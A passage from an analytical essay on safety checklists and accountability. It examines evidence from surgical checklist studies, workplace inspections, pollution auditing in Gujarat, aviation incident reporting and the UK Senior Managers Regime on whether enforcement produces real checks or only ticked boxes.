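In June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. The pilot was Stockton Rush, co-founder and chief executive of OceanGate, which operated the submersible. He had gone down in Titan many times, including once alone to almost 4,000 metres. It is hard to think of anyone with more skin in the game, as Taleb and Sandis define it.

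Rush had also received warnings. In 2018 OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he objected in writing that the company had not tested the carbon-fibre hull properly. That year, submersible industry experts urged Rush to have an independent body certify the vessel, as most operators of such craft do. He refused, and argued publicly that certification slowed innovation. At the end of a dive in 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang, and sensors recorded a change in how the hull responded to pressure. OceanGate did not investigate this adequately and used the same hull the following summer. The US Coast Guard concluded in 2025 that the accident was preventable.

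The Titan case counts against the hope that exposure to a risk makes leaders look for dangers that aren't on the checklist. Rush's employees and peers warned him of a specific danger, and he explained it away. Sharing the risk may also have made him more persuasive, since a passenger could reasonably take the owner's presence as a sign that the vessel was safe. The case does not refute Taleb and Sandis, because they do not claim that exposure is enough on its own.

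A single disaster cannot show how owners usually behave, because owners who scrap a doubtful hull do not make the news. People willing to dive in an experimental submersible are also probably more confident than most, and the confidence that put Rush at risk may also have led him to dismiss the warnings. Titan dived in international waters without certification, and no regulator had approved its hull. An independent certifier with the power to keep the vessel on the surface could have stopped the dive without changing Rush's mind.

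### The reply that people must see the danger

Those who defend personal risk as a motive can answer much of this by saying that it only motivates people who see the danger. Rush thought his hull was sound, the hospital staff did not expect to fall ill, and the Bedford pilots presumably never imagined the controls locking. In the decision rule, even the loss of one's life adds almost nothing if p is close to zero.

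Some evidence supports this. In another part of the go-around survey, researchers gave pilots an imaginary approach and randomly varied the conditions. Poor braking on the runway had a particularly large effect, reducing how much instability pilots would accept before going around. They took more care when they could see why they needed to. The fact that pilots missed fewer control checks for a time after Bedford also supports this.

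*Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007) is an observational study of road maintenance crews in Britain, who also work under many safety rules. It distinguishes two kinds of risk. Some risks remain even when a crew follows best practice. Others have known outcomes that workers underestimate. The reply about perceived danger applies well to the second kind, but with the first, a worker may see the danger perfectly and still have no safe way to do the job.

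But the reply is circular if the only evidence that people didn't see a danger is that they skipped the check, because then no amount of skipping could count against the personal-risk view. A fair test has to change what people think about the danger and then measure what they do. Robertson and colleagues (1974) tried this with seat belts in a US town where two separate cables carried television to different homes. They ran advertisements for belts on only one cable for nine months, and roadside observers then found no difference in belt use between drivers from the two sets of homes. The advertisements may just have been unconvincing, but the laws that came a decade later increased belt use among the same kind of driver.

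Roth and colleagues' game showed that knowing the odds is not always enough either. So the reply must be that people have to feel the danger when they decide, which is much harder to arrange than telling them about it.

Checklists often include an item because people cannot otherwise tell whether something is wrong. A pilot can see a flooded runway, but a locked rudder looks and feels normal until he tries to move it. If risk to their own lives makes people careful only when the danger is apparent, it will help most with hazards they would have noticed anyway and least with the hidden faults that checks exist to find.

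## Whether enforcement produces real checks or ticked boxes

If fear for their own lives does little to make people find hidden faults, an institution might do better by requiring them to look. Surgery is a good test of this because the operating team faces almost no physical risk if it skips the surgical checklist, and many hospitals and governments have made the checklist compulsory since 2009. Deaths after surgery are also common enough for researchers to count, whereas airline crashes are too rare to reveal much about any one checklist.

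### Eight hospitals that tried the list

Much of the enthusiasm for the checklist comes from *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, by Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009). They collected data on 3,733 patients before eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced the checklist, and on 3,955 patients afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

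Those rates correspond to about 56 deaths before and 32 after. With numbers this small, a rough 95% interval for the fall in deaths runs from 18% to 65%.

Each of these hospitals had a local investigator in charge and the support of its administrators. The researchers told them which safety steps their staff had been missing, sent a training video and visited every site. The study therefore shows what may happen when a hospital introduces the list with a lot of help, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a hospital is simply ordered to use it.

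The study by Haynes and colleagues also had no comparison group. They thought that if only some operating rooms in a hospital used the list, staff would carry the new habits to the others. The whole study took less than a year, which they argued was too short for a background trend to produce such a large change.

The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the incision. Staff did all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7% afterward, so more than four in ten patients still missed at least one. The pattern was less clear at individual hospitals.

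| Hospital | All six steps, before | All six steps, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

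Staff at hospital 1 were already doing nearly all the steps, yet complications fell by 40%. At hospital 4, staff did the steps slightly less often than before, and complications still fell by about a quarter. The improvement at hospital 5 is easier to explain. No patient there got all six steps, because staff almost never did the airway assessment, but the share who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

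At the other hospitals, the introductions and briefings that the list requires may have produced the improvement, but the researchers could not measure them. The cause may also have been something other than the list, such as the Hawthorne effect, in which people often perform better when they know they are being studied. The improvement did not depend on whether an observer was in the room, but staff with no observer present could still have known that their hospital was in a study.

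### Ontario makes hospitals report

Ontario came much closer to testing enforcement. From July 2010, its health ministry required hospitals to publish the share of operations in which they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. The study covered 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 operations.

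After adjusting for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%. The odds of death were 9% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, so the change could be due to chance. The complication rate barely fell, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

The list may still have had an effect. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 lives saved in three months, which would easily justify a few minutes' talk before each operation. But the Ontario data rule out anything like the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals. A fall of just under a fifth is about the only figure that fits comfortably inside both confidence intervals.

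Ontario hospitals' overall reported compliance with the checklist was 92% in the spring of 2010 and never below 98% after that. But the nurse or other coordinator usually judged whether the team had completed the list. The figures appeared on a public website, where a hospital would have looked bad if it reported 80%. Hospitals that reported 99% had little reason to ask how well their teams had done the checks.

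Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, thought the most likely explanation for the disappointing result was that the teams had not really used the list. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports his editorial on the study.

### What observers saw in the operating room

A study at a children's hospital in Texas gives some support to Leape's suspicion. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter, Hawkins and their colleagues (2012) sent observers to watch 142 operations. The hospital's records showed that teams had used the pre-incision checklist in every operation, but the observers reported that teams covered an average of four of its 13 items and never completed all of them. Teams nearly always confirmed the patient's name and the procedure, but often left out much of the rest. Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced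 the checklist.

The gap varies elsewhere. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, collected 854 direct observations from ten hospitals in a state where hospitals had described the list as standard practice, and judged compliance suboptimal. Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, found that teams at a university hospital in Basel read the pre-incision section exactly as the protocol required in 87% of the cases observed. Ticking boxes is therefore common but not inevitable. However, the Basel teams openly noticed the observer in 21% of cases, and some may have taken more care as a result. Salgado, Barber and Danic instead used audio recordings and scored how well the team carried out each check.

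Compliance and fidelity can also differ within the same set of operations. Periop Leader, a trade publication, describes 591 operations in which teams covered about 96% of the pre-incision items whether or not a delay followed. Their fidelity scores were lower, at 77.1% in operations with a delay and 80.5% in the others. Most of the delays came from missing or faulty equipment, which a team might discover in time if it took the check seriously. The difference in fidelity is small, and a disorganised team could both rush its checks and forget its equipment. Still, a hospital that counted only completed items would have missed this difference.

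The most direct way to measure whether a team is really doing a check is to plant an error and see whether anyone catches it. *Surgical safety checklist*, a letter by Tartaglia and Matos (2022), discusses an experiment published in 2021 in which two paediatric surgeons did this. During some pre-incision checks, the surgeons secretly gave a wrong detail, such as the wrong name, side or allergy. Their teams spoke up only a little more than half the time, and the nurse could have ticked every box even when nobody did. Some who stayed silent had presumably stopped listening, while others may have noticed the error but not wanted to correct a senior surgeon.

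### Whether weak fidelity explains the disagreement

Failure to carry out the checks properly would explain why a list that seemed to halve deaths in eight hospitals made little difference in a hundred. Urbach and colleagues consider this possibility, and cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the list in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Compared with patients treated before the list was introduced, those with a fully completed list had 77% lower odds of dying. Patients with a partly completed list had about the same odds as before, and those with no list had 57% higher odds.

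But no checklist is likely to prevent three-quarters of surgical deaths. Surgeons probably skip the list when a patient is bleeding to death because there is no time for it, and that patient is much more likely to die for reasons unrelated to the list. Urbach and colleagues think this sort of selection probably explains much of the pattern.

Defenders of the list could also argue in a circle, blaming every disappointing result on poor use and crediting every good one to the list. The Ontario researchers did not observe any operations, so nobody knows how thoroughly those teams carried out the checks.

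The results from the eight hospitals also give little support to the fidelity explanation, since complications fell about as steeply at some hospitals where the six measured steps did not improve as at those where they did. Success in one area of care also doesn't guarantee success in another. Michigan had cut line infections in intensive care, but a checklist-based programme for surgery in the same state improved neither complications nor deaths, according to Roybal, Tsao and colleagues in *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery*.

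The 2009 and Ontario results may differ partly because Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. The largest improvements in the 2009 study came from hospitals that had been doing badly. In its four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. Ontario is also rich, and about 60% of the operations there were day cases, which patients rarely die from. Among Ontario patients who stayed overnight or longer, and among emergencies, deaths fell by roughly 8% or 9%, which could also be chance.

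Luck and selective publication could also have inflated the earlier results. After 101 Ontario hospitals adopted the list, complications fell significantly at six and rose significantly at three. Chance alone would produce two or three significant changes in each direction. If only the six had published their results, readers would have concluded that the list worked very well.

### Longer follow-up and background trends

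Urbach and colleagues counted operations in Ontario between three and six months after each hospital started using the surgical checklist. They got similar results with somewhat longer and shorter periods, but they could not look several years ahead. A team might take more than six months to stop treating the checklist as a form. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, includes a study by de Jager and colleagues of 21,306 operations over five years at an Australian hospital, which introduced the checklist about halfway through. The fall in deaths became statistically significant only two to three years after that.

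A longer study has a different problem, because surgery tends to get safer even without the checklist. The best attempt to deal with both problems is *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019), which covers about 6.8 million surgical admissions from 2000 to 2014. All acute hospitals in Scotland adopted the checklist between 2008 and 2010.

| Period | Yearly fall in the surgical death rate |
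|---|---|
| Before hospitals adopted the list | 0.003 percentage points |
| While they were adopting it | 0.069 percentage points |
| Afterwards | 0.019 percentage points |

Ramsay and colleagues associate the checklist with a 36.6% relative reduction in deaths. A steady background trend cannot explain this reduction, because the death rate was almost flat before 2008. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general change in Scottish hospitals is not a good explanation either.

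But the list arrived as part of a national programme that also trained staff to improve care and changed other hospital practices. Any other change specific to surgery in those three years would look like an effect of the checklist. No Scottish hospitals were left without the list to serve as a comparison. Haynes and Gawande, who helped develop the list, co-wrote the paper, as did the Scottish government's clinical director for healthcare quality, so all three had some stake in a good result.

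Random assignment deals with background trends better. When Urbach and colleagues wrote, no randomised trial had shown that the list worked. A year later, Haugen and colleagues (2015) published a trial that randomised the order in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals started using the list. The share of patients with complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this drop was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that the list can prevent complications, at least when researchers help to introduce it, and weaker evidence that it saves lives.

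Hospitals in South Carolina could choose whether to join a checklist programme. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2017 that the death rate fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals that completed it and rose slightly at the others. Hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme are probably trying to improve in other ways too, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the checklist.

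The list seems to have a real but modest effect when teams use it properly, and the 2009 study probably overstated that effect. Ontario's mandate evidently got staff to record the list as done, but it is much less clear that it got them to do it well. The province's death rates would look much the same if a modest benefit had reached only some patients.

### Improving what the observers saw

Staff at the Texas hospital where teams had covered four of 13 items later helped adapt the list to children's surgery, and the hospital clarified who should do what, according to *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, including Levy, 2014). Until then, people had expected the surgeon to run the list, but nobody had spelled out the surgeon's role, according to ECRI (2014), a US patient-safety organisation.

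Over two years, the rate at which teams carried out the checks rose from 30% to 96%. The share of observed operations in which they completed every item correctly rose from 0% to 61%. The hospital combined better design with a form of enforcement, in which observers watched operations and staff received report cards on the results. The researchers cannot say how much each part contributed. Unlike Ontario's enforcement, this hospital's relied on direct observation.

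### Cameras in the operating theatre

Overdyk and colleagues (2016) tested that kind of monitoring on a much larger scale in *Remote video auditing with real-time feedback in an academic surgical suite*. Auditors watched 23 operating rooms through cameras. To pass a check, the team had to use the list, pay attention, spend long enough on it and do it at the right point in the operation. The researchers then randomly chose some rooms to receive immediate feedback through display boards and text messages, and later extended it to every room.

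| Pause in the operation | Passed at the start | Rooms without feedback | Rooms with feedback | Later, feedback in all rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anaesthesia | 25% | 40% | 64% | 91% |
| Before the incision | 16% | 77% | 84% | 95% |
| Before the patient leaves | 32% | 51% | 68% | 84% |

The share of pre-incision checks that failed fell from five in six at the start to one in twenty by the end. This is strong evidence that an institution can make people who face no physical risk themselves check properly.

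The rooms without feedback also improved a lot. Staff moved between rooms and must have heard about the scheme, and some may have improved just because they were being watched. Only the gap between rooms with and without feedback reflects a random comparison, and for the pre-incision check that gap was just seven points. The rest of the improvement could have other causes, although it is hard to think of one that would raise the pass rate from 16% to 77% so quickly.

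The auditors also judged attentiveness from a video. A surgeon who has learned to stand still and face the nurse can look attentive while thinking about the operation. The study did not test whether teams caught more errors or whether fewer patients came to harm. Combining the cameras with planted mistakes like those of the two paediatric surgeons would be well worth doing.

Quicker feedback also shortened preparation for the next scheduled operation, which took about 41 minutes on average in rooms that received it and 48 in the others. Staff may accept cameras more readily if they get home earlier.

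### Hand hygiene when the monitoring stops

*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) examines the effects of monitoring over several years in 71 hospital units. Staff wore electronic badges, and sensors recorded whether each person used a soap or gel dispenser when entering or leaving a patient's room.

Staff cleaned their hands considerably more often once the units began to monitor individuals, though the effect varied widely between units and some of the gain faded with time. When units stopped monitoring, hand hygiene fell below its original level. The enforcement view predicts that hand hygiene will decline when monitoring stops, but not that it will end up worse than before monitoring began.

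One explanation is that monitoring changes people's sense of why they do something. A nurse who used to clean her hands for her patients may come to do it because of the badge, and lose that reason when the badge is gone. If so, monitoring weakened the concern for patients that had worked in the earlier experiment with signs above the dispensers. Hofmann worked on both studies. Staff may also have taken the end of monitoring to mean that managers no longer cared. However, the units that stopped monitoring were not chosen at random, and a unit that gives up an expensive system may already be losing interest in hand hygiene.

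The sensors recorded dispenser use, but not how thoroughly people cleaned their hands. Dispenser use is still harder to fake than a tick on a form, because someone who has walked over and pushed the lever has little reason not to rub their hands together.

### Random workplace inspections

Outside inspectors cannot watch a workplace every day, and the simulations by Erev and colleagues suggest that rare inspections with large penalties should have little effect. However, a study in California found that inspections reduced injuries. The state's workplace safety agency picks some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't.

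Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected businesses relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected businesses lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. Inspections were assigned at random, so background trends and safety-minded managers are unlikely to explain the difference. However, the estimates are imprecise, especially for cost.

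Employers probably did not achieve the drop in injuries by pressing workers not to report them. The data came from workers' compensation claims, which cover treatment and lost wages, so workers had a reason to resist. Employers would also find it much easier to talk someone out of claiming for a sprained wrist than for an amputated finger. If they had mainly suppressed small claims, the number of injuries should have fallen by a larger percentage than their total cost, but the cost fell by more.

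A single visit could have a large effect because inspectors can order an employer to correct the hazards they find, and many corrections last. A machine guard, once installed, protects workers on every shift, including those who would rather work without it, whereas a surgical team has to repeat the checklist for each patient. The California study measured injuries, not checks, so it doesn't show whether workers became more careful. The fall in injuries may owe as much to better equipment as to better behaviour, in which case enforcement worked by making employers pay for safer design.

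### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants must hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution can expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed these arrangements for a random half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians remeasured some of the same chimneys soon afterwards to check whether the auditors had reported truthfully. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

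Under the usual system, the audit reports greatly understated pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates, a kind of air pollution, exceeded the legal limit, and nearly all the plants passed a mandatory inspection on paper. Independent measurements put the true share of readings above the limit at 59%. Auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had picked a convenient number.

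With the new arrangements, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Average plant emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk from an honest report because the regulator can close a plant or have its power and water cut off.

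The researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee, the re-checking and the bonus together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. An auditor on a fixed fee could become lazy if nobody repeated the measurements. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own outside testers creates much the same conflict of interest, although its testers may care more about their reputations than Gujarat's auditors did.

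More inspection is not always enough. In a related experiment published in 2018, the same researchers arranged for the Gujarat regulator to inspect a random group of plants about twice as often as usual. Inspectors found more violations, but the plants hardly cut their pollution. The regulator reserved serious penalties for extreme polluters and was already good at choosing those for inspection, so the extra visits mostly turned up moderate violations that it did not punish.

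### What separates the two kinds of enforcement

The decision rule needs a small change to cover hollow checks, like those of the invented pilot who recited his list without looking. Let t be the trouble of ticking the boxes, c the trouble of doing the check properly, and h the chance that someone detects a hollow check, with pL and S as before. Once a rule has made everyone tick the boxes, a person also does the check properly if

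c − t < pL + hS

Suppose, with invented figures, that a surgeon would pay $15 to avoid the time and irritation of a proper pause, but only $1 to avoid ticking the boxes. He also expects to suffer $4 worth of harm himself if he ticks them without doing the check. Skipping the check therefore leaves him $10 better off, and enforcement has to offset that. If a camera catches nine in ten skipped checks, a penalty as unpleasant as losing about $11 is enough. If an occasional visitor catches one in a hundred, the penalty has to be worth $1,000. If the only evidence is the surgeon's own record, no realistic penalty is large enough.

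To produce real checks, enforcers must therefore first observe the work or equipment directly. The auditors in Overdyk's study watched people, and California's inspectors looked at machines as well as the employer's safety manual, whereas Ontario's ministry saw only percentages.

A hollow check is detected only if someone notices it and is willing to report it, so the chance of detection is the chance of noticing multiplied by the chance of reporting. Gujarat's auditors visited every plant, but if about 59% of readings were too high and the auditors reported only 7% as such, at most about one violation in eight reached the regulator. A nurse who fills in the form for a surgeon she works with every day faces a milder version of the same problem, particularly if her hospital is proud of its 100% score.

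The report then has to lead to some consequence. The consequence can be mild, since a text message seems to have been enough in the operating theatre. But Gujarat's extra inspections achieved little because the regulator did not act on most of the findings.

How long the benefit lasts depends largely on what the enforcement changed. If an inspector gets an employer to fit a safety guard, the benefit can last without further inspections. But if sensors change only what people do each time they enter a room, managers should plan to keep monitoring them, or expect the behaviour to stop when the sensors are removed.

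## Whether punishing individuals improves checks or hides failures

Cameras and sensors let an institution see whether people do a check. Without them, it often learns of a missed check only if the person responsible admits it, and the threat of punishment gives that person a reason to keep quiet. Imposing personal accountability may therefore make people more careful but also less honest about the checks they miss.

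In a hypothetical hospital, staff miss 100 checks a year and report 60 of them. The hospital then starts disciplining people for missed checks. Staff take more care and miss only 80 a year, but they report just 16. Managers see missed checks fall by nearly three-quarters, although the real fall is a fifth. Unreported misses rise from 40 to 64, and nobody can correct their causes because managers don't know about them.

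A person who notices their own mistake can report it and face the sanction, S, or stay silent and face it only if somebody else finds out. If q is the chance of that, and b is what the person would give to see the problem fixed, they report it when

b > (1 − q)S

Suppose people who report their own mistakes pay the full penalty, and others discover one unreported mistake in ten. Staying silent then saves an average of $900 when the penalty is $1,000 and $9,000 when it is $10,000. Unless discovery is certain, a heavier penalty gives people more reason to stay silent. The effect reverses if the institution waives the penalty for people who report. Reporting then costs nothing, while silence costs an average of $100 or $1,000 in these examples, so a heavier penalty gives people more reason to report.

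In 2001, Denmark changed its law to protect air traffic controllers from punishment for incidents they reported. Controllers reported 15 incidents in the year before the change and about 980 in the year after, according to a 2004 guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry safety group. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The actual number of such incidents is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so controllers had probably not been reporting most of them. However, the new law also made it an offence not to report, so the increase does not show how much protection from punishment would achieve on its own.

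### What a report to NASA protects

Under the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who reports to NASA within ten days can avoid a penalty, and the report is kept confidential. The FAA set up the programme in 1975 and had NASA run it so that pilots would not have to confess to the agency that can suspend them. NASA stamps the part of the form that identifies the pilot, sends it back as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA has never breached that confidentiality, and the FAA may not use a report against anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

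The second protection matters when the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. It can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the certificate if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the competence to fly.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
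4. The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Pilots can file as many reports as they like, because the five-year condition applies only to findings of violation. But NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. So a pilot who forgets the flaps has good protection if they notice in time, but none if they crash. The scheme gets its information from near misses, and investigators handle accidents.

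The first condition, that the violation be inadvertent, is the most awkward one for checklists. In 1979 an airline captain landed a Boeing 737 at the wrong airport in Wyoming and reported it to NASA. A federal appeals court decided in 1982 that he did not qualify for the waiver. The judges compared two people who spill coffee. One turns suddenly and knocks the cup over, which is inadvertent. The other didn't mean to spill it either, but chose to put the cup on the edge of the table. By that reasoning, a pilot who forgets a check keeps the waiver, but one who decides to run the list from memory and misses an item may lose it.

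Pilots who habitually skip a check therefore have the weakest protection, although their employers and regulators could learn a lot from them. They can still report in confidence, since the FAA won't see the report, but they gain little by doing so. The reports are also a poor measure of how often anything happens, and NASA enters fewer than a fifth of them in its database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

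### Where just culture draws the line

Just culture is a policy that protects people who make or report honest errors but punishes reckless conduct. In a widely used version by David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, managers console someone who made a slip, coach someone who drifted into a risky shortcut without recognising the danger, and discipline someone who knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk. Most routine violations fall into the middle category. The FAA's waiver has no such category because it classes violations only as inadvertent or not.

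To decide which category applies, managers often ask whether a similarly trained colleague would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, they should look for a fault in the job. The Bedford pilots rarely completed the control check, whereas crews left it out entirely on about 2% of business flights, so a typical colleague would not have acted as they did. But a typical colleague would have landed from an unstable approach, since crews abandoned the landing on only about 3% of them.

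This is fair to the individual, but it makes people less likely to be held accountable as a violation becomes more widespread. Someone has to be responsible for what the whole group does, which is one argument for making executives liable.

### The FAA's move towards correction

In 2015 the FAA applied similar thinking to violations its own inspectors find. Under its Compliance Program, an inspector can respond with counselling, training or a change of procedure if the person or company is willing and able to comply. Intentional or reckless conduct still requires legal action, and so does failing to complete an earlier correction.

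The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, reviewed the change. *Aviation Safety* (2020) reports that the FAA office that oversees pilots and airlines closed 4,998 enforcement actions in 2012 and 881 in 2019. Across the agency, most of the fall was in warning letters and similar administrative actions, which dropped from over 6,000 a year to under 2,000. Legal actions such as fines and suspensions fell only slightly. The typical fine stayed between $5,000 and $6,000, and the typical suspension rose from 60 days to 90. The FAA mostly replaced letters with conversations, so its experience is weak evidence of what happens when a regulator stops punishing people.

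Officials in six of seven field offices told GAO that cooperation had become easier to get. But the FAA had not measured whether the policy was meeting its two stated goals, making flying safer and encouraging people to share information. Only three of eight offices had begun to evaluate the policy, and officials mostly relied on examples of its use. GAO also noted a report by the transport department's inspector general that the FAA had let an airline operate many aircraft for nearly two years in violation of weight and balance rules. A regulator that prefers to cooperate can wait too long for an airline to correct a problem.

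By May 2025 the FAA had shown GAO four years of annual internal assessments, and GAO closed its recommendation. These assessments track such things as whether people correct the violations that inspectors find, but they can't show what would have happened under the old policy. The FAA has since moved back towards punishing drone operators. In January 2026 it required staff to take enforcement action against every drone flight that endangers the public, according to AAAE's *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions* (2026).

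### American executives who did not know

US food and drug law is much stricter with executives. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive of a misdemeanor because of their position, even if they did not take part in the violation or know about it.

The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo company that bought, relabelled and shipped drugs, some of which were mislabelled or below strength. A jury convicted him but not the company, and in 1943 the Court upheld his conviction five to four. The majority thought it fairer to put the risk on someone who could at least find out about a danger than on customers who could do nothing about it.

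John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Park about Baltimore. He asked his staff, who told him the manager there was dealing with it. Inspectors returned in 1972 and found improvements, but also further signs of rodents. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

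The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction in 1975. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. He could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent it. Delegating to people he trusted was not enough, particularly after the same problem had appeared in Philadelphia. In the Court's view, executives have a duty to look for violations as well as fix the ones they hear about.

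The penalty can be much heavier than Park's $250 fine. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, and in 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an Iowa egg company to three months each after a salmonella outbreak that sickened thousands of people. The same Act covers food supplements, so this is probably the law that Tsetis says kept him awake.

Because ignorance is no defence, executives have a reason to find out about problems. But failing to act on a written warning makes conviction easier, so there is also a reason to keep warnings vague. Prosecutions are rare, and companies whose executives fear them may differ from others in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much the doctrine has improved food or drug safety.

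### British bankers and named duties

Britain's Senior Managers Regime is meant to settle in advance who is responsible for what. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016, to insurers since 2018 and to most other financial firms since 2019. It is part of the wider Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which also requires firms to certify every year that less senior staff in risky jobs are fit to do them.

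Each senior manager has a written statement of duties, and a firm must submit a map showing how all the duties fit together. The head of operations, for example, answers for internal operations and technology. Regulators approve senior managers before they start. When part of the business breaks the rules, the manager responsible for it is liable only if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. They must also take reasonable steps when they delegate. Parliament originally passed a harsher version that required managers to prove they had taken such steps, but the government dropped it before it took effect.

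In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, decided that TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had not done enough before the launch to make sure that the supplier running the system was ready. It fined him £81,620, according to the law firm Linklaters, and regulators fined the bank £48.5 million. The personal fine, though much smaller, probably hurt Abarca more than the bank's fine hurt any individual shareholder. It also showed other managers that accepting a supplier's assurance is not always a reasonable step.

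Such cases are very rare. City AM's 2024 article *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reported that the other main regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had opened 68 investigations since 2017 and closed about half, but had issued final notices to only two people. A later fine on the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank was only the third successful case by either regulator against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*. Linklaters says that about one in 5,000 senior management roles is under FCA investigation at any one time.

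The largest of the three known fines is probably the £642,430 that Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, paid in 2018. Even if every open investigation ended in a fine that large, the expected loss would average about £130 per senior role. The real threat is greater, because an investigation can also damage a career. Still, managers are so unlikely to face one that the penalties themselves probably deter little, if managers learn from experience as Erev and colleagues' simulated people did.

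The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) is nevertheless positive. In its survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA admits that a regulator should be cautious about answers from firms it regulates. According to Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, about 120 firms took part, fewer than a tenth of those the PRA regulated.

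An independent survey by the Banking Standards Board is a little more convincing because it asked employees about their bosses. In 2019, 66% of bank staff believed their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, up from 58% in 2016. But this also measures opinion, and the group of employees surveyed widened over time.

Evidence on what people did is thinner and harder to read:

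| Evidence on conduct | What makes it hard to interpret |
|---|---|
| Firms reported nearly 400 events from 2014 to 2018 that led them to cut someone's variable pay | The pay rules are older than the regime, and PRA could not confirm that the regime added anything |
| Firms notified the PRA of 16 conduct breaches by senior managers in about four and a half years | Managers may have behaved well, or firms may have kept quiet |
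| Firms reported 92 people to the FCA for conduct breaches in 2016 and 3,072 in 2021 | The regime covered far more firms by 2021 |

The last row comes from the law firm Allen & Overy, which thinks the increase also reflects a change in how firms behaved. None of the three rows measures whether banks ran their checks more carefully.

The second row may reflect the same problem as the hospital example. A firm must notify the regulator if it disciplines a manager for misconduct with a formal warning, suspension, dismissal or pay cut. It must also give a future employer a reference covering the past six years. The PRA found firms nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment, and thought some references might be unnecessarily punitive. A firm that wants to spare a valued colleague can speak to them informally instead, which leaves no record for others to learn from.

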